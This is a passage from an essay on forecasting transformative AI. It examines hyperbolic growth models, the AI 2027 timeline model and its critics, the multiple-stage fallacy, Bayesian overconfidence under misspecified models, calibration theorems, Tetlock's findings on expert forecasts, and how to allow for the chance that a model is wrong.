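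The equation has already failed in one famous case. In a 1960 article in *Science*, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted it, with b close to 1, to estimates of world population over the previous two thousand years. The fit was good, and the curve reached infinity on Friday 13 November 2026. The curve gives about 27 billion people for 2020, but the actual population was about 7.8 billion because population growth had slowed after peaking in the 1960s.

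Davidson's report explains why the fit lasted so long and why it then failed. For most of history, extra output fed more people, more people had more ideas, and better ideas raised output. This loop broke when people began having fewer children as they got richer. Davidson argues that AI could restore it, because a company can turn money into more AI workers by buying chips.

The key assumption is that AI can replace human labour almost everywhere, which would let an economy produce more of every important input. Suppose machines account for 40% of the contribution to output and workers for 60%, a common simplification. If the number of machines doubles and the number of workers doesn't, output rises by only 32%. If better technology adds another 10%, the total rise is 45%, well short of double, and growth slows as machines accumulate. But if AI does the work, the economy can double its workers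 along with its machines. Output then doubles, and the same improvement in technology raises it to 2.2 times the original. If the economy spends a fixed share of output on new machines and AI workers, their growth rate is now 1.1 times what it was before, which corresponds to b of about 0.12.

Replacing labour isn't quite enough to get this result. If technology didn't improve, doubling every input would only double output, so b would be zero and growth would be steady, though possibly very fast. The result therefore also depends on research continuing to improve technology as AI does more of the research, and on all other inputs to production, such as energy, expanding too.

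People who doubt the argument usually dispute one of these requirements. Research may get harder as people make the easier discoveries, so that twice the effort produces much less than twice the progress. Chip factories and power stations take years to build, and governments may forbid some uses of AI. The most general objection is that tasks only people can do will limit growth. Suppose AI does 90% of all work at no cost, but the remaining 10% needs people and has no substitute. If everyone moves to those tasks, people can do ten times as much of them, so output can rise at most tenfold. After that, the growth rate depends on the human workforce again.

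A tenfold rise would still be one of the largest economic changes in history, and if people were needed for only 1% of tasks, the ceiling would be a hundredfold. Bottlenecks can therefore make the equation fail eventually but still allow years of explosive growth. In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (2023), Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu consider nine objections, including regulation and physical bottlenecks, and think most are unlikely to be decisive. They conclude that explosive growth is plausible if AI can broadly replace human labour, but that high confidence in it is unwarranted.

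Someone can accept all of this without accepting a date, because the fast growth begins when AI can replace labour, and the equation doesn't specify when that will be. With b at 0.12 and growth at today's 3%, the infinite point is 276 years away. If automation first lifted growth to 20%, the infinite point would come 41 years after growth reached that rate.

### Doublings that keep getting shorter

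The timeline model published with *AI 2027* applied the same mathematics to AI's abilities, and there it did force a date. The model forecasts when an AI company will have a superhuman coder, an AI that can do any coding task its best engineer can do, but much faster and more cheaply. The simpler of its two methods extends METR's measurements of time horizons at an 80% success rate, starting in spring 2025 with a horizon of 15 minutes and a doubling time of 4.5 months. The authors gave a 45% probability to each doubling taking 10% less time than the one before.

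In that version, n doublings take 45 × (1 − 0.9^n) months.

| Doublings | Length of task reached | Months if doublings shrink by 10% | Months at a constant rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8 hours | 18 | 22.5 |
| 10 | 256 hours, or about six working weeks | 29 | 45 |
| 20 | About 130 working years | 40 | 90 |
| Any number | Any length | Under 45 | No limit |

The curve again follows the growth equation, with b at about 0.15. Anyone who accepts that the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10% less time must therefore accept that AI will manage tasks of any length by early 2029, including whatever length a superhuman coder needs. The model's two main forecasters disagreed about that length by a factor of 80. Nikola Jurkovic put it at about six weeks of work, and Eli Lifland at ten years. Lifland's requirement would take more than two years longer to meet than Jurkovic's at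 a constant doubling time, but less than eight months longer with shrinking doubling times.

The pseudonymous computational physicist titotal (2025) examined the model's equations and code in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* and criticized this curve in particular. titotal showed that the time until it becomes infinite is the first doubling time divided by the shrinkage, here 4.5 months divided by 0.1, so the starting horizon doesn't affect it. A Reddit user had tried starting the simulation at 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes. The most likely arrival date was still in 2026, although the median moved to 2035 because the model didn't always use shrinking doubling times.

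Lifland and his co-author Daniel Kokotajlo replied in December 2025 with *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*. They argue that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling. In their view, doublings get easier because the AI is more capable, so the doubling time depends on the horizon rather than the date. This is a good reply to the nanosecond test. Fifteen nanoseconds is about 36 doublings below 15 minutes, and applying the 10% rule backwards over those doublings gives a first doubling time of 16 years. The horizon would then take more than 160 years to become infinite.

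Lifland and Kokotajlo give two arguments that doublings should get shorter. The first is that an AI much better than people at everything would have no limit on its time horizon, because METR measures a task by how long a person needs for it, and such an AI could do any task a person could. If AI reaches that level after a finite amount of progress, the horizon must at some point grow faster than exponentially. Second, they think short tasks depend more on separate pieces of specialist knowledge, while very long tasks depend mostly on planning, dividing up work and noticing mistakes. In their view, an AI that can do these things over one year needs to learn relatively little to do them over two.

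titotal doubts both arguments. People have written far more tutorials and worked examples for short tasks than for long ones, so a system that learns from examples might find long tasks harder. titotal also rejects the idea of an infinite horizon, as *AI 2027*'s forecasters had half done themselves. In the original forecast they had pointed out that METR counts how often an AI succeeds, whether or not people would do better. If success keeps becoming rarer as tasks get longer, even an AI that beats every human could have a finite horizon.

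The argument from infinite horizons is the stronger of the two, but it implies only that doublings must eventually get faster, which is much less than the model assumed. Lifland and Kokotajlo call it conceivable that the pace stays constant for years first, though they expect the acceleration to show earlier. Lifland also estimated how hard successive doublings would be, without looking at what his estimates implied for the curve. The estimates suggested that the curve was too aggressive at short horizons relative to long ones, and that the strong acceleration would begin at horizons somewhere between weeks and months.

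How much the doublings shrink matters as much as whether they shrink. With the same first doubling, the limit is 90 months if each doubling is 5% shorter than the last, and 30 months if each is 15% shorter. The original model used 10% in every simulation with shrinking doublings, so the published range of dates left out one of the most important uncertainties. Lifland used a range of percentages in his next version, and in the rebuilt model of December 2025 he kept the same kind of curve with a median of 8%.

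### Testing the curve on past data

If nothing special happened on the day the simulation starts, a curve that describes the future should also describe the past. titotal ran the model backwards from 2025. The version with shrinking doubling times didn't match METR's earlier measurements, and the version labelled exponential was closer but not a strong fit. That version wasn't really exponential, because the model assumed in every simulation that AI would increasingly speed up AI research. Run backwards, this part of the model implied that progress in 2025 was 66% faster than in 2022. Jurkovic himself estimated that AI tools had made progress in algorithms only 3% to 30% faster.

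Lifland and Kokotajlo traced most of the problem to a mistake in the code. In the model, AI multiplied the speed of research by 1.1 at the start and by 8.5 once superhuman coders existed. Between those points, the code took a geometric average of the two multipliers, which gives 3.06 at the halfway point. Lifland had meant to average only the extra speed, 0.1 and 7.5, and then add back the 1, which gives 1.87. The mistake matters even more for past dates, because the faulty version allowed the multiplier to fall below 1, as though AI tools had once slowed researchers down.

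After the correction, the curve in which each doubling takes less time than the last fitted the past much better. The forecasters admit that this was largely luck, because they hadn't run the test before publication, and they say they would have found the mistake if they had. The curve with a constant doubling time now fitted the three oldest measurements worse than before. The forecasters replied that METR had measured the oldest models with a different kind of task and that those points deserve less weight.

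The better fit shouldn't persuade anyone that the curve is right, because several other curves fit as well. titotal fitted two curves, each with three adjustable numbers, to the 11 data points METR had at the time and saw almost no difference in how well they matched. Yet one curve reached an infinite horizon by 2030, while the other gave a horizon of a few months at that date. titotal then drew six curves, each with a plausible story behind it, and calculated when each would meet the two forecasters' requirements.

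| Story | Reaches Jurkovic's requirement | Reaches Lifland's requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Doublings shrink by 20% | Mid-2026 | Mid-2026 |
| *AI 2027* model with Jurkovic's settings, shrinking by 10% | Mid-2026 | End of 2026 |
| The fast growth of 2024–25 continues at a constant rate | Mid-2027 | Mid-2029 |
| Growth speeds up gently and never becomes infinite | Mid-2029 | Mid-2031 |
| METR's long-run exponential trend continues | 2031 | 2035 |
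| Growth levels off | Never | Never |

titotal doesn't endorse any of these stories or think them equally likely. Lifland and Kokotajlo write that they agree with this part of the critique and would happily have published it themselves. Their defence is that people have to make decisions that depend on the date, and that a flawed model combined with intuition is better than intuition alone.

The data don't show that the shrinking curve is the right one, so a forecaster who uses it is relying on the arguments about skills and infinite horizons, which she could doubt without being inconsistent. But if she rejects the curve, she has to accept that AI will never have an infinite horizon, that it will reach one through a late and sudden jump, or that it is a very long way from having one.

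Correcting the mistake in the code moved Lifland's median by nine months. Together with changes suggested by another critic, Peter Johnson, and a few made by the authors, this correction moved the median from August 2027 to November 2029 and cut the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55% to about 30%. Lifland and Kokotajlo call revisions of this size normal, and mention that fixing an error in a later model by Davidson moved its median for transformative AI from around 2040 to around 2030.

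### Ten steps to 0.4%

Consistency can force a forecast in the other direction too. In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely* (2023), Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders asked when AI would be able to do nearly all valuable work, including physical work, at human cost or less. They listed ten things that would have to happen by 2043 and estimated the chance of each, assuming the earlier ones had happened.

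| Step | Probability, given the earlier steps | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Someone invents the algorithms | 60% | 60% |
| AI learns new tasks faster than people do | 40% | 24% |
| Running it costs under $25 an hour for the equivalent of one person | 16% | 3.8% |
| Cheap, capable robots exist in large numbers | 60% | 2.3% |
| Production of chips and power expands enormously | 46% | 1.1% |
| Regulation does not derail it | 70% | 0.74% |
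| AI itself does not cause a long delay | 90% | 0.67% |
| War does not derail it | 70% | 0.47% |
| Pandemics do not derail it | 90% | 0.42% |
| Economic depression does not derail it | 95% | 0.40% |

Few of these numbers look extreme, but anyone who accepts all ten must be 99.6% sure that it won't happen by 2043. The geometric mean of the ten probabilities is 58%. It would have to be 79% for the overall probability to reach even 10%.

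Critics of this method call it the multiple-stage fallacy. The main example in Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of reasoning, is a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver. In August 2015 he listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to become the Republican presidential candidate. He gave Trump at best a 50% chance at each, and so at most a 2% chance overall. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four of the six. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the other two, but prediction markets gave Trump 75%.

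Arbital accepts that a low number may have been reasonable in 2015. The mistake was in the estimates for the later stages. If Trump won the early contests, that would show that Silver had misjudged him, so Silver should have given him a much higher chance of winning the rest. Forecasters know this rule, but when they only imagine being surprised four times, they find it hard to revise their opinions as much as they would if it really happened.

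The effect can be large, as an invented example shows. Suppose there is a 20% chance that AI is easier than most people think, in which case each of ten steps has a 95% chance of success. Otherwise each has a 50% chance. The probability that all ten succeed is then 12%, and nearly all of it comes from the case in which AI is easy. A forecaster who gave every step its initial 59% chance and multiplied them would get 0.5%, less than a twentieth of the true figure, because they would have failed to update on earlier successes. Once five steps have succeeded, AI is probably easy, and the sixth has an 89% chance of success.

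Lists of stages can also leave out alternative routes. Trump won so many delegates that the last of Silver's stages, a fight at the party convention, never took place. One commenter called Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's forecast "unnecessarily conjunctive" because it left out such routes. For instance, if researchers found algorithms much more efficient than the brain, AI could be cheap to run without enormous progress in chips. The commenter compared the method to estimating the chance that five random numbers have an above-average total by requiring each number to be above average. That gives one in 32, but the correct answer is one in two.

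One author replied in the same discussion that they had multiplied conditional probabilities, as the rule requires, and that some of their figures would otherwise have been far lower. The author also denied assuming that AI could never be more efficient than a brain. On this view, the small product reflected uncertainty about each step, and it was the critics who were overconfident, because they had to be nearly sure of each step.

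The rule itself is beyond dispute. The probability that several things all happen is the probability of the first, times that of the second given the first, and so on. The method also has practical advantages. The blog post *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* describes how its writer used it to decide whether to pay for cryonics, the freezing of a body after death in the hope of later revival. He wanted the answer to be yes, but his estimate fell below the minimum probability he had set beforehand. The post argues that listing the steps makes people think each one through and helps them avoid the planning fallacy, the habit of underestimating how long projects take.

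*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* warns that the opposite method, listing many ways for something to happen, can go wrong in the same way. Ten independent routes with a 10% chance each give a 65% chance that at least one works. If the right figure for each was 3%, the total should have been 26%. A forecaster who dislikes Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's ten hurdles can therefore get almost any answer by listing ten routes instead.

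A fair critic has to say which of the ten numbers she would change. The last five are open to an obvious objection: if the algorithms, robots and chips all exist by 2043, then war and depression evidently didn't prevent them. The last five make sense only if the first five were estimated without considering such disasters. But setting the last five to 100% raises the result only to 1.1%.

The technical steps matter more, especially the 16% for running costs. In the reply to titotal, Kokotajlo recalls disputing a forecast by Sanders whose median estimate for the computing needed to run transformative AI was 8 to 10 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) above GPT-4's. He thought this was far too high. Yet raising each of the first three steps to 90% still gives only 7.6%. To reach 20%, a critic must also be more optimistic about robots, chip production or the risk of disruption, or argue that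 success in the first steps would make the later ones much easier. The last argument seems most promising, because AI that learns quickly and costs little to run could help design the robots and chip factories.

Someone could also accept the 0.4% and still expect dramatic changes soon, because an AI that did all of a company's research but could not repair a roof would not meet this milestone.

### If every view is wild

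Many people doubt early dates without examining any model. They reason that humans have existed for hundreds of thousands of years, so it would be a remarkable coincidence to be alive in the decade when AI transforms the world. Holden Karnofsky, then one of the heads of Open Philanthropy, replied to this kind of doubt in *All Possible Views About Humanity's Future Are Wild* (2021).

Karnofsky believes people could develop the technology to settle the galaxy this century, probably with the help of advanced AI. He admits this sounds wild, since it would make our century one of the most important in billions of years. But he thinks the alternatives are wild too. Someone more conservative might expect this to take 500 years, or even 100,000. On a chart of the galaxy's whole history, 100,000 years is too short to see, so this person also believes we live at an extraordinary moment. A sceptic might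 say it will never happen. Karnofsky replies that something would then have to keep a technological civilisation on one planet for as long as it lasts, which is also a strong claim.

The sceptic has a better answer than Karnofsky allows. She can give a 50% chance, rather than certainty, to people never settling the galaxy, and find nothing strange in having no idea what would prevent them. But she still gives the other 50% to a future in which our time is very unusual, so Karnofsky is still right that she can't dismiss a forecast merely because it implies that we live at a special time.

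The argument gives very little support to any particular date, because some views are much more surprising than others. The galaxy is more than 10 billion years old, so a conservative who expects the change within 100,000 years already accepts a coincidence of roughly one in 100,000. But a decade is only a ten-thousandth of 100,000 years, so someone who expects the change within ten years is making a far more specific claim.

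An even spread over 100,000 years would be a poor starting point, since AI research began only in the 1950s and economic growth has been unusually fast for two centuries. Karnofsky uses growth to narrow the range in a companion essay, *This Can't Go On* (2021). If the world economy grew by 2% a year for another 8,200 years, it would become more than 10^70 times as large, which he thinks exceeds the number of atoms in the galaxy. Growth at anything like today's rate must therefore end within that time, either by slowing down or by speeding up and hitting a limit sooner.

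Suppose a forecaster is sure that transformative AI will arrive within the next 8,200 years, and thinks it equally likely to arrive in any of the 820 decades. She would give the next decade a chance of about 0.12%. To raise this to 50%, she would need evidence with a combined Bayes factor of about 820, such as three independent pieces of evidence with factors of a little over 9 each. Measurements of what AI can do might provide that much evidence, but the wildness of the alternatives can't, because even the conservative view that the change will come in 500 years implies a world just as wild as the view that it will come in 2030.

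## How a wrong model grows confident

Bayes' rule only compares hypotheses with one another, so even a Bayes factor of 820, which would persuade almost anyone, doesn't show that the favored hypothesis is true. If every hypothesis a forecaster considers is false, evidence can still produce very large factors and make her nearly certain of one of them.

### Two false hypotheses about a fair coin

Suppose a coin is fair, but a forecaster considers only two possibilities: that it lands heads 40% of the time, or 60% of the time. Statisticians call such a model misspecified, because none of its possible settings matches the process that produces the data. She starts with even odds. A head is 1.5 times as likely on the 60% hypothesis, and a tail is 1.5 times as likely on the 40% hypothesis. A head and a tail therefore cancel out, and only the difference between their numbers matters:

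odds on 60% = 1.5^(heads − tails)

With a fair coin, the difference between the number of heads and tails is typically about the square root of the number of tosses. For 10,000 tosses that is 100, so there could be 5,050 heads and 4,950 tails. The odds are then 1.5^100, or about 4 × 10^17 to one. (Statisticians often use the natural logarithm of the odds, here about 40, so that they can add instead of multiply.) She is now practically certain that the coin's true rate of heads is 60%, although it has come up heads only 50.5% of the time.

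Yang and Zhu (2018) use this example in *The good, the bad, and the ugly* to show that moderate probabilities become rare as data accumulate.

| Tosses | Typical excess of heads or tails | Odds on the favoured hypothesis | Chance that she is less than 99% sure of either |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 58 to 1 | 73% |
| 1,000 | 32 | About 430,000 to 1 | 27% |
| 10,000 | 100 | About 4 × 10^17 to 1 | 9% |
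| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | About 10^176 to 1 | 0.9% |

The 60% hypothesis predicted about 6,000 heads in 10,000 tosses, and 5,050 is 19 standard deviations below that. But the 40% hypothesis predicted 4,000, which is even further from the result, and her calculation only compares the two hypotheses with each other. A fair coin is nearly 10^80 times as likely as a 60% coin to produce these tosses. If she had given fairness a starting probability of one in a billion, it would have ended up with almost all the probability. She gave it zero, so no evidence could raise it. She could have kept some probability for "neither of these", or compared the number of heads with what her favoured hypothesis predicted, as Gelman and Shalizi recommend in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*.

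The problem also disappears if she allows every value between 40% and 60%. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (2014) makes the same point about a similar pair, 20% and 80%. Richer models can be harder to repair. Grünwald and Langford showed in 2007 that with infinitely many hypotheses, a Bayesian may keep most of her probability on bad ones forever, even though the bad one she prefers keeps changing.

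More tosses won't make the forecaster with two hypotheses settle on one of them. The excess of heads over tails wanders, and sooner or later it will swing far enough the other way to make her just as certain of the opposite. Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, showed more generally that under certain conditions a forecaster with a false model ends up with her probability concentrated on a particular set of hypotheses. If the set has more than one member, she may never settle on one of them, or even on fixed odds between them.

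Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, proved for a much wider class of models that the probability concentrates near the allowed hypotheses with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth. This divergence is the average amount per observation by which a hypothesis's log-probability for the data falls below that of the true process. When the true coin is fair, the divergence is about 0.02 for both the 40% and the 60% hypotheses, so neither permanently keeps most of the probability.

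If one hypothesis is closer to the truth than the other, it eventually wins. Autzen (2017), in *Bayesian Convergence and the Fair-Balance Paradox*, regards this case as much more benign, but it may take many tosses for the better hypothesis to win. When Yang and Zhu compared 42% with 60%, the worse hypothesis received more than 99% of the probability in 14.8% of runs of 1,000 tosses. The chance of such a mistake stayed above 1% until the number of tosses passed 11,611. This mistake does not arise when the two hypotheses err in the same direction, as 40% and 42% do.

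### Rival models that are both wrong

Yang and Zhu wanted to explain why probabilities so often come out at 100% when biologists use Bayesian methods to work out the family trees of species from their DNA. This is so common that many papers report only the exceptions. Some of that certainty must be spurious, because the same data can give contradictory trees under different assumptions about how DNA changes. Those assumptions are always simplified, so even a model that contains the true tree is false.

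In one simulation, Yang and Zhu let some positions in the DNA change faster than others, then analysed the data as though all positions changed at the same rate. The true evolutionary tree had one very short branch, which made it hard to distinguish from other trees. With 10,000 positions, the analysis gave the true tree less than 1% of the probability in a quarter of the data sets, and gave a false tree more than 99% in a sixth of them. They expect the analysis to favour the true tree given unlimited data, but found too many confident errors at every length they tried between 1,000 and 100,000 positions.

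Some statisticians would call this user error, because the forecaster asked which of two hypotheses the tosses favoured and Bayes' rule gave the correct result. Yang and Zhu acknowledge this view, but reply that all models in real research are simplifications and that a good method should not be so sensitive to the choice between them. Both points seem right, and she would be wrong to treat the result as the probability that the coin lands heads 60% of the time.

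Someone who considers only a fast and a slow worldview of AI progress is in a similar position if the truth lies between them. Suppose she reads 400 independent reports, each favouring one of the two views by a factor of 1.5, and which view each report favours is as random as a coin toss. One view will typically end up with about 20 more reports than the other, which gives odds of more than 3,000 to one in its favour.

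Someone who overrates the precision of her measurements will also become too confident. In another of Yang and Zhu's examples, a person takes readings from an accurate balance but considers only two possibilities, that it reads too high or that it reads too low. If she knows how much the readings scatter, she ends up more than 99% sure of one or the other about 2% of the time. If she thinks the scatter is a third of its real size, this happens 44% of the time, according to their formula.

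### Why a coherent forecaster cannot expect to be miscalibrated

The coin lands heads half the time both when the coin forecaster gives heads 60% and when she gives it 40%. Anyone who compared her forecasts with the results would see that she was badly calibrated. Dawid (1982) proved in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* that a coherent forecaster can't expect her own forecasts to be badly calibrated.

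Dawid considered a forecaster who gives a probability of rain each day and learns the result before making the next forecast. Someone then selects a set of days, such as all the days when she said about 30%, using only what she knew when she made each forecast. If the set is infinite, she must be certain that the share of rainy days in it will approach her average forecast for those days. Each forecast already accounts for everything she has learned, including her earlier errors, so by her own probabilities the remaining errors have no predictable pattern and average out.

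Suppose that over a long period the temperature has exceeded the forecaster's median forecast on 80% of days. An outsider would adjust her next forecast upward. She can't coherently do so, because her forecast already accounts for those misses. Dawid would not accept this because no realistic forecaster has so much faith in her own calibration. He advised people to trust their own probabilities, as they would a statistical program's output, until the results conflict with them, and then to change or discard them. He admitted that this is incoherent and that nobody can guarantee it will work better. He also thought it doubtful, though not impossible, that a coherent set of probabilities could correct its own calibration, and Oakes (1985) proved that none can.

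The statistician Joseph Kadane, in a comment published with Dawid's paper, accepted the theorem but thought it less troubling. The theorem assumes a forecaster who has decided in advance how she would respond to every possible observation and future discovery. Kadane saw no reason for such a forecaster to change anything after a run of misses. But no human being could plan for everything, so a real forecaster has good reason to take her misses seriously, because she may have failed to think of something.

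### Belot's charge of arrogance

The coin forecaster went wrong because she had excluded the truth. In *Bayesian Orgulity* ("orgulity" is an old word for pride), Belot (2013) argues that coherence makes people overconfident even when they exclude nothing. He grants that some problems are easy. For example, a forecaster who spreads her probability over every possible bias of a coin will almost certainly find the right one if she sees enough tosses.

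His main example is harder. A forecaster sees an endless sequence of 0s and 1s, one digit at a time, and must judge whether it is periodic, meaning that one block of digits repeats for ever. No finite number of digits can settle this, because any opening might continue either way. Suppose she is open-minded, so that whatever she has seen, some continuations would raise her probability of "periodic" to at least 50% and others would lower it below 50%. An opponent who knew her probabilities could then stop her from ever reaching a stable answer:

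1. Show her digits that bring the probability to 50% or more.
2. Continue with digits that bring it below 50%.
3. Go back to the first step, and repeat without end.

Sequences like this are typical in one mathematical sense. Suppose two players build a sequence by taking turns adding as many digits as they like. A property is topologically typical if the second player can force the sequence to have it. Here, whatever the first player does, the second can always make the forecaster change her mind and change it back. Yet the forecaster must assign zero probability to seeing a sequence on which she fails.

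Belot objects that she has to be certain of success. He doesn't blame her for failing, since any other open-minded method would fail in the same way. She may suspect that she will fail, but her probabilities can't reflect that suspicion if they are coherent. Belot finds the same problem in Dawid's theorem. It might snow on exactly those days when she gives snow less than a 50% chance, and miscalibration of this kind is topologically typical for every coherent forecaster, however sure she is of avoiding it.

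In one of several replies, *Standards for Modest Bayesian Credences*, Kadane, Schervish and colleagues argue that Belot's standard of modesty defeats itself, because anyone who followed it would need extreme opinions about long-run frequencies. In the game, the second player can always add a huge run of 0s or 1s, so in a typical sequence the share of 1s swings forever between almost none and almost all. A forecaster who expected typical sequences would therefore have to be sure that frequencies never settle down. Kadane and colleagues would rather judge modesty by whether people who disagree let new facts resolve their dispute.

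Huttegger (2015), in *Bayesian Convergence to the Truth and the Metaphysics of Possible Worlds*, thinks most of the worry disappears if we consider learning from a finite number of observations, however large, instead of an infinite sequence. Elga, and later Nielsen and Stewart, allowed a forecaster to doubt that she will reach the truth by giving up the rule that the probability that one of infinitely many exclusive possibilities is true equals the sum of their separate probabilities. *Deceptive Credences* (2020) objects that a forecaster whose probabilities break this rule can become certain of a falsehood. *Pride and Probability* (2024) adds that Belot's result depends on the problem, because reaching the truth is typical for several classes of problem, but every sufficiently complex class includes some for which it isn't.

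These replies weaken the charge that coherence is arrogant in general. Huttegger's reply applies well to AI forecasters, who will never have an infinite sequence of observations. But a coherent forecaster must expect to be well calibrated whether her model is good or bad, so that expectation is not evidence for the model.

### Explaining results away

People who forecast AI rarely apply Bayes' rule mechanically, and they have another way to stay confident. A worldview yields predictions only when combined with side assumptions, such as that a test measures what it is supposed to measure. When a result contradicts a prediction, a forecaster can keep her worldview and reject a side assumption instead.

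Suppose someone who expects transformative AI soon sees a new model do badly on a benchmark of week-long programming projects and says the testers gave it poor tools. Someone who expects it late sees a model score 90% on a set of difficult mathematics problems and says the solutions had leaked into its training data. Either explanation may be right.

Both sides have made adjustments of this kind. The *AI 2027* forecasters discounted METR's three oldest measurements because they came from a different kind of task, and Tadepalli denied that METR's report on Anthropic was relevant to the step to TED-AI.

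A forecaster with a reasonable excuse for a bad result should still lose some confidence. Suppose the first forecaster is 95% confident in her early date and 90% confident, independently, that the programming benchmark is fair. On a fair benchmark, she gives a low score a 5% chance if she is right about the date and a 70% chance if she is wrong. On a flawed one, the chance is 60% either way. After a low score, if she is right about the date, there is a 57% chance that the benchmark was flawed, so blaming the benchmark seems plausible to her. But her confidence in the date should still fall from 95% to 74%. A second low score, on an unrelated benchmark with the same probabilities, should reduce it to 31%, and a third to 6%. If she blames the benchmark each time and stays at 95%, she is treating three merely plausible excuses as certain.

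The same low score can also make people disagree about the benchmark. The forecaster who began 95% confident in the early date should now put the chance that the benchmark is flawed at 45%. A colleague who gave the early date only 5% but otherwise agreed with her should put that chance at 9%. Each may then think the other is judging the benchmark by whether its result was convenient, although both have followed Bayes' rule.

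An adjustment is legitimate when it leads to a new prediction that can fail. If poor tools caused the low programming score, the same model should do much better with good ones. If leaked solutions caused the high mathematics score, that score should drop sharply on newly written problems of equal difficulty. Forecasters should say how large a change they expect before anyone runs the new test. If the mathematics score stays at 88%, the forecaster who blamed a leak can no longer use that explanation and has to reconsider his late date. If it falls to 50%, he has correctly predicted something his opponents probably didn't expect.

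The two real adjustments can also be tested, though one test would take much longer. If the oldest measurements fitted the constant-doubling curve badly because of the kind of task used, the same models' results should move closer to the curve when they are tested on newer tasks. Tadepalli's position would be wrong if TED-AI followed a superhuman AI researcher within months, but nobody can observe that until the superhuman researcher exists. Someone who complains that a benchmark "doesn't measure real intelligence" predicts nothing unless they also describe a test that would measure it.

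Forecasters have to apply the same adjustments to results they like as to results they dislike. If success on short, tidy tasks is weak evidence about real work, then failure on them is weak evidence too.

### Tetlock's study of political experts

The psychologist Philip Tetlock followed political experts for almost 20 years and reported the results in his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*. According to the Long Now Foundation (2007), he had heard partisans excuse failed forecasts by saying they would be proved right later, and he wanted a way to score forecasts.

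Tetlock's usual question had three possible outcomes, according to Collins in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*. For example, a government might lose strength, keep its position or gain strength at the next election, or economic growth might fall into one of three ranges. The expert divided ten points among the outcomes according to how likely each seemed. Tetlock then scored the answers for calibration and for discrimination, which is how well a forecaster's probabilities separate events that happen from events that don't. Ana, the weather forecaster who said 50% every day, had no discrimination.

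The 284 experts came from politics, universities, business and journalism, and answered questions inside and outside their fields. WNYC Studios' *The Guessing Game* puts the total at more than 82,000 predictions, and the Long Now Foundation at 28,000. Both figures probably describe the same answers, since each question called for three probabilities. Tetlock told Knowledge at Wharton that his major finding was that political experts are "pretty seriously overconfident".

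Experts who explained most events with one big idea, whom Tetlock called hedgehogs, forecast worse than foxes, who drew on many ideas. A summary by the investment site Validea, *Forecasters are Usually Wrong, But Foxes Are Better At It*, describes foxes as people who integrated "apparently contradictory worldviews". The hedgehogs' worse results suggest that a tidy, unified view doesn't make forecasts more accurate. The coin example shows one possible reason. A person who averaged 40% and 60%, instead of choosing between them, would have given heads a 50% chance, which was exactly right.

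It isn't clear how far this carries over to technology. Tetlock asked about politics and economics, where elections, wars and crises regularly interrupt trends. Some technical quantities have followed one trend for decades, and a hedgehog who expected computer chips to keep improving at their usual rate would probably have forecast computing power better than most foxes. Forecasts of transformative AI depend on trends like this, but also on what companies and governments do, which is much closer to what Tetlock studied.

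His result is also an average over many people and questions, and hedgehogs forecast both early and late dates for AI. A forecaster's reliance on one big idea is a reason to widen her range of dates, but not to shift it earlier or later.

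## Allowing for the chance that the model is wrong

Tetlock's result gives a forecaster a reason to widen her range of dates, but no way to work out by how much. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, offer one. They imagine a report that puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. That figure is right only if the report's argument is sound, and even an argument that looks watertight has far more than a one-in-a-billion chance of hiding a flaw. A reader who wants the probability of the event itself has to add up two cases:

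P(X) = P(X | sound) × P(sound) + P(X | unsound) × P(unsound)

X is the event, and the vertical bar means "supposing that". When the argument is a forecasting model, P(sound) is the forecaster's trust in it. P(X | unsound) is her fallback, the probability she would give X if she learned the model was unsound.

Suppose a model gives a 90% chance of AGI by a certain year. A forecaster who trusts the model at 60% and has a fallback of 15% gets

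0.90 × 0.60 + 0.15 × 0.40 = 0.54 + 0.06 = 60%

A colleague has a model that gives only 0.4%, the figure Allyn-Feuer and Sanders reached with their ten steps. She trusts it at 90%, and her fallback is 20%:

0.004 × 0.90 + 0.20 × 0.10 = 0.0036 + 0.02 = 2.4%

About 85% of her answer comes from the fallback, although she thinks there is only a one-in-ten chance that she needs it. In odds, both forecasts moved by a factor of six, one from 9:1 to 3:2 and the other from 1:249 to about 1:41. The colleague trusted her model far more, but she had to move just as far because its output was so extreme.

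The table applies her trust and fallback to other outputs.

| Model's output | Her final probability |
|---|---|
| 99.9% | 92% |
| 50% | 47% |
| 10% | 11% |
| 1% | 2.9% |
| 0.1% | 2.1% |
| 0.001% | 2.0% |

Her own probability can't fall below 2%, however small the model's output. So she should treat the last two models almost identically, even though their outputs differ by a factor of 100.

Ord and his co-authors focused mainly on tiny probabilities of disaster, though they note that the same doubt lowers very high estimates. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) describes an extreme example, a talk in which the physicist Michelangelo Mangano mentioned probabilities below 10^-40 for a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator. If there were a one-in-a-billion chance that his argument was flawed, and a one-in-a-billion chance of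 disaster if it was, the true probability would be 10^-18, which is 10^22 times higher.

Ord and colleagues admit that their method may itself be mistaken. In their example, the formula raises a report's estimate from one in a billion to about one in a million. They suppose there is a 90% chance that readers should take such reports at face value. With only a 10% chance that the formula is right, the estimate should still be about one in ten million, a hundred times the report's figure.

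### How often careful arguments fail

Journals retracted about 6 in 100,000 papers in a large biomedical database. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate, from a statistical model, that the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal's papers received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals. Even this higher rate is a lower bound on the rate of serious flaws, because journals retract a paper only when somebody notices a flaw that matters.

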